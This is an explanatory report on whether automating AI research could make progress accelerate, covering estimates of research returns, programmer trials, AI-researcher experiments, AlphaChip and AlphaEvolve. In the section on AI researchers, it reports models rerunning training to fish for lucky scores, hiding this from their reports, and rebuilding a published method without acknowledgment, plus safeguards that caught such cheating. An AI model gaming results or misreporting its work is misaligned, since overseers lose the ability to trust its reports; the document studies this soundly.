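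Some economists dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, used US census data on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 and found that the returns to research had risen sharply. They attribute weak productivity growth partly to research becoming obsolete faster as companies compete more closely. This seriously challenges the estimates based on company sales, since a good invention may earn little if a rival soon improves on it. It matters less for chips, because a rival's success doesn't reduce the number of transistors on a chip.

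### Three fields of AI research

The closest historical evidence for the software loop comes from AI research. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, compared existing estimates of software progress in three fields with the growth in published papers, which they used as a proxy for research effort. Chan and colleagues instead describe the measure as a count of authors. Software progress here means needing less compute to train a system to the same level of performance.

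| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision (interpreting images) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | About 1.2 | 0.38–2.71 |

All three central estimates are above 1, but two of the intervals reach well below it. The intervals are wide partly because Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of progress for each field, not yearly figures, and had to assume that progress was steady. They suggest that the pace may have changed with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

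Computer chess has much better data, because ratings record how programs improved over time. A comparison by Tadepalli puts its returns to research lower, at 0.83, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.53 to 1.12. This result from the best-measured case doesn't support the higher figures, but it doesn't refute them either, because chess programs differ a lot from language models.

Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort using OpenAI's compute spending and staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. Weighting each by its share of research costs, they estimate that effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Training efficiency improved about threefold a year, so r is just under 1. Cunningham and colleagues reach a rough value of 1 by assuming that efficiency and effort both triple every year. They found no public data on how much companies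 spend on running AI systems for research, one of the inputs their method needs.

### Seventeen months to a tenfold speed-up

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's results to work out how fast progress could accelerate after full automation. Averaging the central estimates for the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The growth rate of software quality, A, is proportional to A^(λ−β), or A^0.39, so each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 31 per cent, and the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before.

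For the first doubling they used 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency. The second then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 and the ninth about two weeks. A tenfold rise in the growth rate takes about 8.5 doublings, which they rounded up to nine:

4.5 months × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year's progress at the original pace would take about five weeks. The calculation starts at today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate speedup from adding millions of AI researchers.

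Less than two months after the tenfold speed-up, the same equation reaches infinity, so it must fail at some point. It may fail much earlier, because from the third doubling on, each doubling takes less than three months, the length of a large training run today. To keep that pace, companies would have to gain more than one doubling from each run or avoid full retraining.

A λ of 1.40 is also suspicious, because it means that doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress 2.6-fold. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that the ratio λ/β is still about right. But the 17 months depend on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio. The earlier example, with λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, has nearly the same ratio, but each doubling takes 87 per cent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 31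 months instead of 17.

Small changes in r matter even more. In the next table, only β changes, while λ stays at 1.40 and the first doubling still takes 4.5 months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 37% shorter | 11 months |
| 1.39 | 24% shorter | 17 months |
| 1.2 | 15% shorter | 27 months |
| 1.1 | 8% shorter | 4 years |
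| 1 | The same | Never |
| 0.9 | 11% longer | Never (half as fast after about 40 months) |

When r is just above 1, software also has to improve far more before progress speeds up substantially. For progress to become ten times as fast, software has to become roughly 370 times as efficient at r = 1.39, and about 70 million times as efficient at r = 1.1. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually drop below 1 as software approaches computational and physical limits, and a loop that accelerates slowly is much more likely to reach those limits before the speed-up becomes dramatic.

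### Which way the errors push

Growth in compute probably makes the estimates of r too high. AI companies bought more chips in the same years that they hired more researchers, so some of the progress attributed to research labour may have needed the extra chips. A software loop has to run on a fixed stock of chips. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of OpenAI's research costs. If labour and compute combine as in the growth equation, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by only 26 per cent, and every estimate of r has to be divided by three. The figure for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and those for the other two fields fall to about 0.4. The correction would be smaller if labour could easily replace compute, which is still an open question.

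Some improvements also work much better in large training runs than in small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that developers who kept increasing their compute became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while those who stayed small gained far less. If compute stopped growing, software progress might therefore slow too, so past data again overstate r for a loop with a fixed stock of chips.

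Most estimates of r leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as further training on particular skills and better tools. This has the opposite effect, making the estimates too low. The table shows the r implied by each of several estimates of yearly progress listed by Cunningham and colleagues. It assumes that research effort grows as fast as staff at leading AI companies, which is just under 2.4-fold a year according to Tadepalli.

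| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Initial training at small scale | 0.5 |
| 2.5 times | Initial training at the largest scale | 1.1 |
| 3 times | Initial training in general | 1.3 |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 1.5 |
| 10 times | All stages of development | 2.7 |

The choice of estimate alone can move r from well below the threshold to far above it. The first row is probably too pessimistic for a leading company, which would have an enormous number of chips even if it bought no more. Counting compute as part of effort, with Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for OpenAI, would lower all the figures by about a quarter.

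Most of these estimates also measure the compute needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers that a company can run depends on the compute needed to run one. Nobody knows how similar the returns to research are for the two kinds of efficiency. Tadepalli's estimate of r, 1.07, gives most weight to efficiency in running models. The compute needed to reach a given score on a set of science questions fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.5 to 6.8. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about an explosion, nearly twice as much as knowing all the other inputs together.

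Counting papers or authors can make r too high or too low. Only the growth rate of the count matters, so a count that always misses half of the researchers doesn't bias r. But r is biased if the number of missing researchers grows faster or more slowly than the number counted. For instance, language models use residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision research, which a count of language papers misses. Ho and Whitfill suspect that university research has grown more slowly than research at AI companies. If so, a measure based only on the companies overstates the growth of effort and makes r too low.

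Tadepalli argues that having more researchers can't make up for lower ability. If so, gains in capability make the loop stronger than these estimates suggest.

These errors don't cancel out in any predictable way. The correction for fixed compute is the largest anyone has worked out, and would by itself bring all three of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates below 1. But the most optimistic figure for overall software progress would more than double r. Ho and Whitfill conclude that more analysis of the same historical data will add little, and they propose experiments instead, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing their progress.

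### From returns to odds

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) bases the odds of acceleration for the three AI loops on estimates of r. For the software loop, it starts with an r of about 1.4 for training image-recognition systems, 0.8 for chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a common method of planning and optimisation) and 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems. It raises these figures because AI systems also become more capable, and lowers them because compute for experiments is limited. This gives a plausible range of roughly 0.5 to 2, and Forethought puts the odds of acceleration at about 50 per cent.

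For chip design, Forethought starts from an r of about 5 for all research inputs together. It lowers this to 3 by assuming that thinking makes up 60 per cent of those inputs, then doubles it to 6 because better chips both run more AI researchers and allow companies to train more capable ones. It cuts the figure to about 4 because the easiest improvements are gone, and lowers it further because experts believe that current chip technology is approaching its physical limits. Forethought still considers r comfortably above 1, but with only about 65 per cent confidence, which leaves a lot of room for errors in these adjustments. The starting figure may be too high if it leaves out the contribution of better computers to past chip research.

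The argument for chip production relies less on measured research. Robots that build more robots give an r of 1 even if their design never improves. Scarce raw materials could lower r, though new extraction methods have usually more than made up for scarcity. Forethought puts the odds at about 80 per cent.

Human population growth is a historical precedent for an accelerating feedback loop. The population grew faster as it got larger, because more people could grow more food and find better ways to farm. By Forethought's rough figures, it took 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Growth has slowed since the late twentieth century, mainly because people chose to have fewer children. A feedback loop can therefore accelerate for centuries and then slow for reasons that have little to do with technology.

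Forethought calls its work a rough research note and did not calculate the odds from a statistical model. When several loops run together, it adds their values of r, and it puts the odds of acceleration at about 75 per cent for software and chip design together and 90 per cent for all three loops. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one would accelerate by itself would already be about 83 per cent for the first two and 97 per cent for all three. Forethought's lower figures make sense because the loops share some weaknesses. For example, all three become weaker at once if greater intelligence adds little to research because physical experiments already limit how fast research can go.

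## Controlled experiments: do AI tools speed up programmers and researchers?

An experiment can measure a tool's contribution directly, at least for a single task, whereas historical estimates of r can't show how much of past progress came from better tools. Researchers let people use the tool for some of the work but not the rest, then compare how long each part takes.

An experiment has to assign the AI tool at random to measure how much time it saves. Suppose a programmer uses an AI assistant for one-hour jobs and does four-hour jobs by hand. The jobs done with AI will take a quarter of the time even if the assistant saves nothing. If a coin flip decides which jobs get the assistant, then with enough jobs both groups will have about the same mix of small and large ones, and any remaining difference in average time comes from the tool.

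Without a comparison group, researchers have to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. Neves, Gama and Garcia (2026), in *Building AI-Intensive Software with AI*, studied six students who built a program that helps newcomers understand old code. The students logged 35 hours of work. The researchers first calculated that the project would have cost 19.4 times as much without AI. They then found they had priced the AI by usage, although the students paid a flat subscription, and had used wages from richer cities. Correcting both mistakes cut the ratio to 9.9. Even that figure depends on an uncheckable estimate that professionals would have needed 329 hours.

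### Programmers with and without AI

The best-known early experiment tested GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked programmers to write a simple web server as quickly as possible. According to *Dear Diary* (2024), 95 professionals took part in spring 2022. Those with Copilot needed 55.8 per cent less time than those without. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives the 95 per cent confidence interval as 21 to 89 per cent, so Copilot may have made them between 1.3 and nine times as fast.

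The task also suited the tool. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that AI models' training data probably included many such servers, and that the programmers could see the automatic tests their code had to pass. In a later trial, 96 Google engineers did a more realistic task. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) reports that those with AI were about 21 per cent faster, though the evidence was weaker once the researchers allowed for other differences between the groups.

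Other experiments followed programmers in their normal jobs. The largest covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third big company. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) puts the average gain at 26 per cent, most of it among junior developers. Senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. Becker and colleagues object that such experiments count things like lines of code or submitted changes, which can rise without anyone getting more done, as when a programmer splits one change into three. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes that these early trials tested tools that complete code or answer questions, not agents that carry out a whole task.

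Becker and colleagues at METR designed a trial to avoid these problems. They recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025.

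Across 246 tasks, the developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 per cent. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted that it would save nearly 40 per cent.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with an interval from 2 to 39 per cent. By chance, the tasks with AI were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Adjusting for difficulty reduced the estimated slowdown from 34 to 19 per cent.

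The developers were free to ignore the AI, so having access to it should not have slowed down anyone who knew when it helped. One explanation is that they were too optimistic about it. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have chosen to use it even when it was slower. Screen recordings show that they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, where they had little to learn from an assistant that lacked their unwritten knowledge of the project. Becker and colleagues warn that AI could speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

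With AI, the developers also wrote 47 per cent more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take. Judged by lines of code alone, AI would have seemed to make them much more productive.

### When people refuse to work without AI

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools. It recruited ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI and the new ones 4 per cent less, but the interval around each estimate includes zero.

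| Trial | Work | Time per task with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 programmers, 2022 | A simple web server | 56% less | 21% to 89% less |
| 96 Google engineers | One larger set task | About 21% less | |
| 16 open-source developers, early 2025 | Their own projects | 19% more | 2% to 39% more |
| 10 of the same developers, from August 2025 | Their own projects | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
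| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | Their own projects | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

METR thinks the real benefit was probably larger, because the trial missed the people and tasks that gained most from AI. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

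Suppose half of a developer's tasks take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it, and the other half take two hours either way. For one task of each kind, AI cuts the total from 22 hours to four. If the developer submits only the second kind, the trial will find that AI saves no time.

Other problems arose during the work. One developer finished none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. Some developers ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, and then struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR calls its data only very weak evidence of how much the speed-up has grown since early 2025.

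This kind of trial becomes harder to run as the tools improve. METR has considered assigning each person to work with or without AI for the whole trial. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but even fewer would agree to take part. Set tasks would solve both problems, but they would also bring back the artificial conditions that made the Copilot result hard to apply elsewhere. Short, well-paid experiments seem the most promising option, though they can't show how people change the way they work over months.

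### AI as the researcher

Trials with programmers measure how much AI adds to a person's work. A loop would have a tool share close to 1 only if AI did the research itself, and several experiments in 2026 tested whether AI could do this.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI asked two AI models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. In the human method, a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the human researchers' paper or had access to the internet. Each received 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and interpret the results.

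On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. It also made training much slower, and the figure falls to 15 per cent after accounting for that. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all. This result may be a poor measure of what such a model could do, because Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research.

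Both models also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until random variation produced a good score, and their notes show they recognised this as misleading. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Fable 5's report barely mentioned the reruns, and Sol's left them out.

Owen and Bye then tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 also started to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original method, so the models had trouble carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one.

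The test covers a single invention, and success in such work can be erratic. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent based on the older model GPT-5 tried to improve on existing methods in five areas of AI, with three attempts at each. It succeeded once in 15 attempts, but that result beat the human researchers' solution. A company that could easily recognise the one good result might tolerate the 14 failures.

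Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the less defined task of investigating the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data fed to a model have changed in character. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of AI use for each question, plus computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed what the agent wrote as if it had been submitted to a leading conference.

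The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, run hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of 11 colleagues had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors.

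The agents failed at choosing what to do. In Brooks's terms, they could do the accidental work of research but not enough of the essential work. They began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours after testing them on small or artificial datasets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. An AI reviewer rejected every draft and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again.

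A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced much the same failures, but two questions are still a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the team were known sceptics about runaway AI progress. They have released the reviews and many of the records so that others can check their judgement.

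### Where AI researchers did better

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) got very different results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, where they gave agents problems with a clear score. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with whatever a user believes. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, testing them and reading one another's results. Each attempt took about half an hour of training on one chip.

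A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. If a model answered honestly 60 per cent of the time before training and 80 per cent after, the method had closed half of the gap. The agents had to improve the model's results on three to five tests at once, because the combined score was zero if any test showed no gain. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's other abilities. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

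For comparison, 28 researchers who averaged two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that on the lying problem, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the researchers 20 per cent. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

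Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unequal. The human researchers never saw how their ideas had performed, so they could not improve them. The agents' figure is also too high because it was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 useless methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of three points, the best would appear to gain about eight points. Luck of that size can't explain the result on lying, but being able to try again after failing might explain much of it. That ability is also a real advantage of AI researchers, which cost about $4 an hour in this experiment, compared with $150 for the human researchers.

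A clear score helps because an agent can learn from hundreds of quick attempts without judging its own work. Wen and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, also report that agents outperformed people on a problem with a clear score, training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. In both cases people had already chosen the question and the measure of success, whereas the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question.

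But the Epoch AI test had clear scores too, and the models still failed. They had to improve an already strong method and match a human result that Owen and Bye had picked because it was a success. Many human ideas fail and never become papers. Chen and colleagues' agents competed with human ideas that had not yet been tested. On three of the seven problems, no human idea improved results on every test without damaging the model's other abilities. The difference between the two results is therefore partly due to the human work used for comparison. A fairer test would give human teams the same question, budget and freedom to experiment as the AI. In July, METR (2026) noted that most tests of AI research report no human result, or only what people achieve in eight or 40 hours.

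The experiments also differed in how easily an agent could fool the people running them. Chen and colleagues' agents cheated in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score, as the models in the Epoch AI test did. Hidden test data and a second AI that inspected the agents' programs kept any such attempt from becoming the reported result. Without these safeguards, people have to check the work, which reduces the time saved. If an agent does a ten-hour experiment in one hour but a researcher needs four hours to check it, the work goes twice as fast rather than ten times as fast.

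Newer models' work still needs checking. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### From one task to the next generation of tools

Even a perfect trial of individual tasks would not show how much faster a whole organisation becomes. If programming takes up 30 per cent of an AI researcher's time and AI doubles its speed, research goes only 18 per cent faster, by Amdahl's law. One person's gain can also create work for others. If a developer with AI sends twice as much code for review to a colleague in the group without AI, the extra reviewing slows the colleague down. The tool then looks better in the trial, even though the team may gain nothing.

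*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes two studies that hint at such effects. In one, open-source projects that used an AI assistant received more contributions but also needed more coordination. In the other, more new applications appeared in software marketplaces, without a matching rise in total use. Researchers could avoid some of these problems by assigning AI to whole companies at random, but there are only a few leading AI companies, and none is likely to give up AI for a year. These companies track their own progress with staff surveys and counts of code, which are open to the errors that misled the developers in METR's first trial.

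A single trial can't measure the tool share either. Measuring it takes at least two trials, one with worse tools and one with better, to show how much research effort rises as the tools improve. METR's two trials with some of the same developers came close to this design, but their reluctance to work without AI spoiled the comparison. Even a good estimate would cover only the tasks in the trials, and it wouldn't show whether companies used the time saved to build better tools.

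Chen and colleagues tested more directly whether one AI model can help improve a stronger one. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data to correct the ten kinds of bad behaviour in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best raised the early version's score for good behaviour to 65 per cent, close to the 72 per cent that the released model reached after Anthropic's full training. Sonnet had thus done a useful part of the work on a stronger model, but the score measured how safely Opus behaved. The experiment did not test whether the training made Opus better at improving its own successor.

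## AI systems in use for designing chips and writing compilers

Companies also use AI on real chips and software. Their reports are poor evidence of how much time AI saves, because there is no comparison group and the companies choose which results to publish. But unlike experiments on single tasks, these reports can show whether an improvement ever reached the AI system that made it, and how long that took.

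### How AlphaChip places blocks

Google has the longest record of using AI to design chips. Since 2020 it has used an AI system, AlphaChip, for one step in designing its own AI chips, the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). AlphaChip decides where to put the large blocks of circuitry, such as memories. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* describes this as a kind of game in which AlphaChip starts with an empty grid and places one block at a time. Other software then arranges the small gates around the blocks and scores the layout on wire length, how tightly the parts are packed and how crowded the wiring is. AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, so it becomes more likely to repeat moves that led to good scores.

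Unlike the layout program that Intel borrowed from Berkeley in the 1980s, AlphaChip carries over what it learns from one chip to the next, because Google first trains it on blocks from earlier TPUs. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean report in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that on one open-source processor, a version without this earlier training took 48 hours to nearly match the pre-trained version's six-hour result. Goldie and Mirhoseini led AlphaChip's development.

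AlphaChip reportedly placed 10 blocks of the TPU v5e, which Google sent for manufacture in August 2020, 15 blocks of the v5p, sent in September 2021, and 25 blocks of Trillium, sent in October 2022. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* reports that AlphaChip's layouts needed 3.2 per cent less wire than human experts' layouts on the v5e, and 6.2 per cent less on Trillium. Google used AlphaChip again for the next generation, Ironwood (Marini, 2025, *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU*). People still chose the architecture, designed the circuits and decided which blocks to give AlphaChip. The TPU team took a long time to trust the layouts, even after AlphaChip was outscoring the experts.

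Shorter wires save power and deliver signals sooner, but saving 6 per cent of the wire can't explain much of the progress between generations. The Star's *Google launches Trillium chip, improving AI data center performance fivefold* (2024) puts Trillium's computing performance at 4.7 times that of the v5e.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

Google described its chip-layout system AlphaChip in *Nature* in 2021 and claimed that it matched or beat human designers. Google did not release the TPU blocks it had used, so outsiders could not repeat the comparison. *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Igor Markov, 2024) reviews two attempts to check the claim on other designs. A second team at Google and a group at the University of California, San Diego found that simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, gave better results in less time. In the San Diego tests,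 a commercial program and a human designer also beat AlphaChip. Markov suggests that Google may have used AlphaChip's layouts mainly for blocks that hardly affect a chip's speed.

Goldie and colleagues reply that the San Diego group gave AlphaChip no practice on other chips, ran only a twentieth as many programs to collect experience as they had, stopped the training early and used older manufacturing technologies. They also point out that Markov co-wrote the second Google team's study and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. They report that in a blind test at Google in 2020, AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program on 13 blocks and lost on four, and beat another by 15 to one. The commercial programs' licences prohibit publishing such comparisons in detail. Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded a chip-design company, so both sides have a commercial interest in the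 dispute.

After this reply, the San Diego group revised its paper, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023). The group started from a pre-trained version of AlphaChip that Google released in 2024, trained it for twice as long as recommended, and added designs for newer manufacturing technology. The table shows the results for one large design, a four-core processor.

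| Method | Wire length (AlphaChip = 100) | Time used |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, already practised | 100 | 21,507 processor-hours |
| Simulated annealing | 87 | 896 processor-hours |
| Human expert | 78 | Under 12 hours of work |
| Commercial program | 70 | 2.6 processor-hours |

This design used an old manufacturing technology, but with a newer one the commercial program's layout still needed 34 per cent less wire than AlphaChip's. Compared with simulated annealing, AlphaChip came closer to the timing targets in six of nine tests, but its layouts needed more wire in seven.

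The public designs are not TPUs, and Google has not released the blocks that AlphaChip was trained on, so AlphaChip may work better on Google's own chips than on the public designs. The evidence that Google used AlphaChip's layouts is much stronger than the evidence that no other method would have done as well.

The outcome of this dispute has limited importance for the tool-making loop. Google says that AlphaChip does in hours what takes people weeks or months, but the experts in the San Diego tests needed less than 12 hours per design, and commercial software already did the same job. Even a perfect AlphaChip would leave people with most of the work of designing a chip. The published version also trained on graphics processors (GPUs) instead of TPUs, so better TPUs did not make it faster. AlphaChip improved from one generation to the next mainly by training on more blocks.

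### Agents that run the design software

AlphaChip performs only one step of chip design, but by 2026 AI agents could operate the design software. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* describes agents that run a simulation, read the results, change the design and repeat until it meets a target. Engineers still set the target and choose the architecture, which determines what the chip does and how work is divided among its parts.

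OpenAI used AI to help design its Jalapeño chip, which went from initial design to manufacture in nine months. People remained responsible for the architecture, while AI helped compare possible designs, turn the architecture into circuits and check them for errors. AI also redesigned some arithmetic circuits. OpenAI reports that these improved on human designs by 56 per cent for one type of multiplier, 21 per cent for a circuit that multiplies and adds low-precision numbers, and 10 per cent for one that adds up results. The larger units that do the chip's main calculations shrank by only 8 to 10 per cent.

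The start-up Architect Labs gave AI a larger share of the work on its Redwood chip. Two engineers wrote the specification, and the company says its AI then designed and checked the logic and wrote the chip's basic software in under two weeks. Redwood exists only on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture. Architect Labs claims 3.4 times the performance per watt of a small NVIDIA computer, but this is a projection for a version that has not been manufactured. Using an FPGA also avoided much of what makes chip design slow, because engineers can correct a mistake in an afternoon rather than the months it may take in silicon.

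Goldie and Mirhoseini's company, Ricursive Intelligence, wants to use AI to design the chips that AI runs on. The news site Infobae reports that it has raised $335 million and hopes to design a chip in a week. Its system arranges the whole chip at once instead of dividing it into dozens of blocks. Goldie wants engineers to supply the ideas and AI to carry them out. Ricursive has announced no dates for mass production, so its funding is evidence of what investors expect rather than of what AI can do.

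New ideas still seem to depend on people. Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out design chip engineers in narrow areas* reports on a project in which language models designed new processor logic rather than only adjusting existing settings. People came up with the ideas and guided the models, which worked out the details. The project took 18 days to gain another 0.9 per cent on one set of tests that engineers had already worked on heavily.

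### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

Software gives AI a shorter route back to itself. Google's AlphaEvolve uses the company's Gemini language models to improve programs, including some that train Gemini. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a cycle that works like this:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an automatic test that scores each version.
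2. AlphaEvolve selects some earlier versions and sends them to Gemini with their scores.
3. Gemini proposes changes. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a slower, stronger one supplies fewer but better ones.
4. The automatic test runs and scores each new version, often with quick checks first to eliminate bad ones.
5. Promising versions go into a database and become the starting points for later rounds.

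Arthur and Polak's simulated circuits improved in a similar way, but their computer combined parts at random and never changed its search method. Gemini makes informed guesses, and AlphaEvolve can also improve its instructions to Gemini. In tests on matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve did worse without this feature, and also with only a small language model. A better Gemini should therefore make AlphaEvolve better, which is one of the links needed for a loop of recursive improvement.

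AlphaEvolve has in turn sped up the training of Gemini. Training Gemini involves multiplying very large tables of numbers, which a TPU has to split into smaller pieces. The best size for the pieces depends on the shape of the tables and the chip's memory. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule for choosing good sizes, using half of the table shapes Google had collected from its engineers, and the rule was tested on the other half. The new rule made the kernel, a small program tuned to the chip, 23 per cent faster on average than the experts' rule had, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

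Amdahl's law explains why the second figure is so much smaller. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19 per cent less time, since 1 − 1/1.23 = 0.19. If p is the share of training time that the kernel took before the change, then

p × 0.19 = 0.01, so p ≈ 0.05

The kernel took about 5 per cent of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would cut training time by no more than that. Training efficiency improves about threefold a year, by earlier estimates, so a gain of 1 per cent equals a little over three days of ordinary progress.

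AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers wasted computing power equal to 0.7 per cent of the total in Google's data centres. Google tested the rule on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not used and then confirmed the saving in its data centres, so this figure is more reliable than one from simulation alone.

Saving engineers' time may matter more than the faster kernel. Novikov and colleagues write that tuning such a kernel used to take several months of engineering and now takes days of automated experiments. Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the earlier time as weeks. Either way, engineers can tune more kernels, and tune them sooner when a new chip arrives.

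AlphaEvolve's first result in chip design was less impressive. It removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a future TPU, and the designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. But the software that Google uses later in the design process found the same saving independently, so the finished chip probably gained little or nothing. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing TPUs. It had also taken two days to find better rules for choosing which data to keep in fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. The company did not give a figure for the new TPUs' gains.

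People still choose the problem and define success. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to a way of computing on encrypted data. It describes a programmer supplying expert instructions, example code and the scoring program. AlphaEvolve can't handle problems that need manual experiments, and a badly chosen score would lead it to improve the wrong thing.

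### Two compilers written by AI

AlphaEvolve can also improve code that a compiler has already optimised. Novikov and colleagues had it edit such code for running a large AI model on GPUs, and the central part of the calculation became 32 per cent faster. Engineers rarely edit this kind of code directly. If they build the same improvements into the compiler, other programs can benefit too.

In 2026, AI agents wrote whole compilers. In February, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work in parallel on a compiler for C, the language most operating systems are written in. In October, the developer Theo Browne published a version of Microsoft's TypeScript compiler that Claude Opus 5.5 had rewritten in the language Rust. TypeScript adds checks for mistakes to JavaScript, the main language of web pages.

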